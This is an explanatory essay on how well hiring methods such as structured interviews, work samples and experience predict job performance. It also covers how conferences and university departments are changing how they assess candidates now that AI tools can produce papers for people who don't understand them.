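Psychologists have compared employers' methods of testing candidates by validity, the correlation between candidates' results and their later job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the standard figures in 1998, and Paul Sackett and colleagues revised them in 2022, mostly downwards. The last column converts each revised figure into how often the method would pick the better of two candidates, if scores and performance follow bell curves.

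| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 times in 100 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set scale. An unstructured interview is a conversation. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job, such as finding a bug in a program.

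Years of experience and years of education both predict job performance poorly. In a 2019 review, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation for years of education at 0.10. These studies compare people who had already met the requirements for the job, so they don't show how others would have done. The low correlations therefore don't mean that a surgeon's medical degree is pointless, since hospitals don't hire surgeons without one.

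The dispute over the revised figures is about who took the tests. Researchers often give a test to current employees, who differ less from one another than applicants do, and this weakens the correlation. They can estimate the correlation among applicants as

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, R comes to 0.36. If u is only 1.1, R is 0.27.

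Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers corrected too much for the narrower range of test scores among current employees. Most of these employees never took the test to get their jobs, so hiring would have narrowed their range of scores only a little. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that hiring on related qualities and the departure of weak employees can narrow the range a good deal. If they are right, the true figures lie somewhere between the two columns. Years of experience would still be a weak predictor of job performance on either view.

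All these figures share a weakness because "performance" usually means a supervisor's rating. That is reasonable for a welder or a programmer, whose supervisor can see whether the weld holds or the program runs. But the supervisor of an adviser on the politics of the next thirty years knows no better than she does whether her advice was good, and may well rate her on how sure she sounds, which is what the test was meant to avoid. An employer can still test her background knowledge, perhaps including a few invented terms to catch bluffing, and ask her seed questions about the coming year.

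### Finished work and the person who submits it

Work samples and publications are evidence of expertise only if the person who submits them understands them, and AI can now produce good ones for people who don't. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. Each paper now needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Asking authors how well they understand their papers would be a poor substitute. In an experiment described in Koch (2026), *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people who solved logic problems with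 an AI's help did about 3 points better but overestimated their scores by about 4.

The video tests authors much as the zip experiments tested people, who found it hard to explain a mechanism they only thought they understood. But an author can rehearse a recording, and nobody can interrupt it. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow also worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. Harry Collins could probably have made an excellent video about gravitational-wave physics, because he could talk like a physicist in that field even though he couldn't do the physics.

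University departments have the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, finds that each part of the usual evidence has become weaker. AI increases the number of papers, authors will word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees start judging them, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. He quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that a three-paper limit is already common in Europe. The limit removes the reward for churning out papers but can't show who understood them, so the faculty group also suggests a "chalk talk", where a committee member can stop the candidate halfway through a proof and ask why the next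 line follows.
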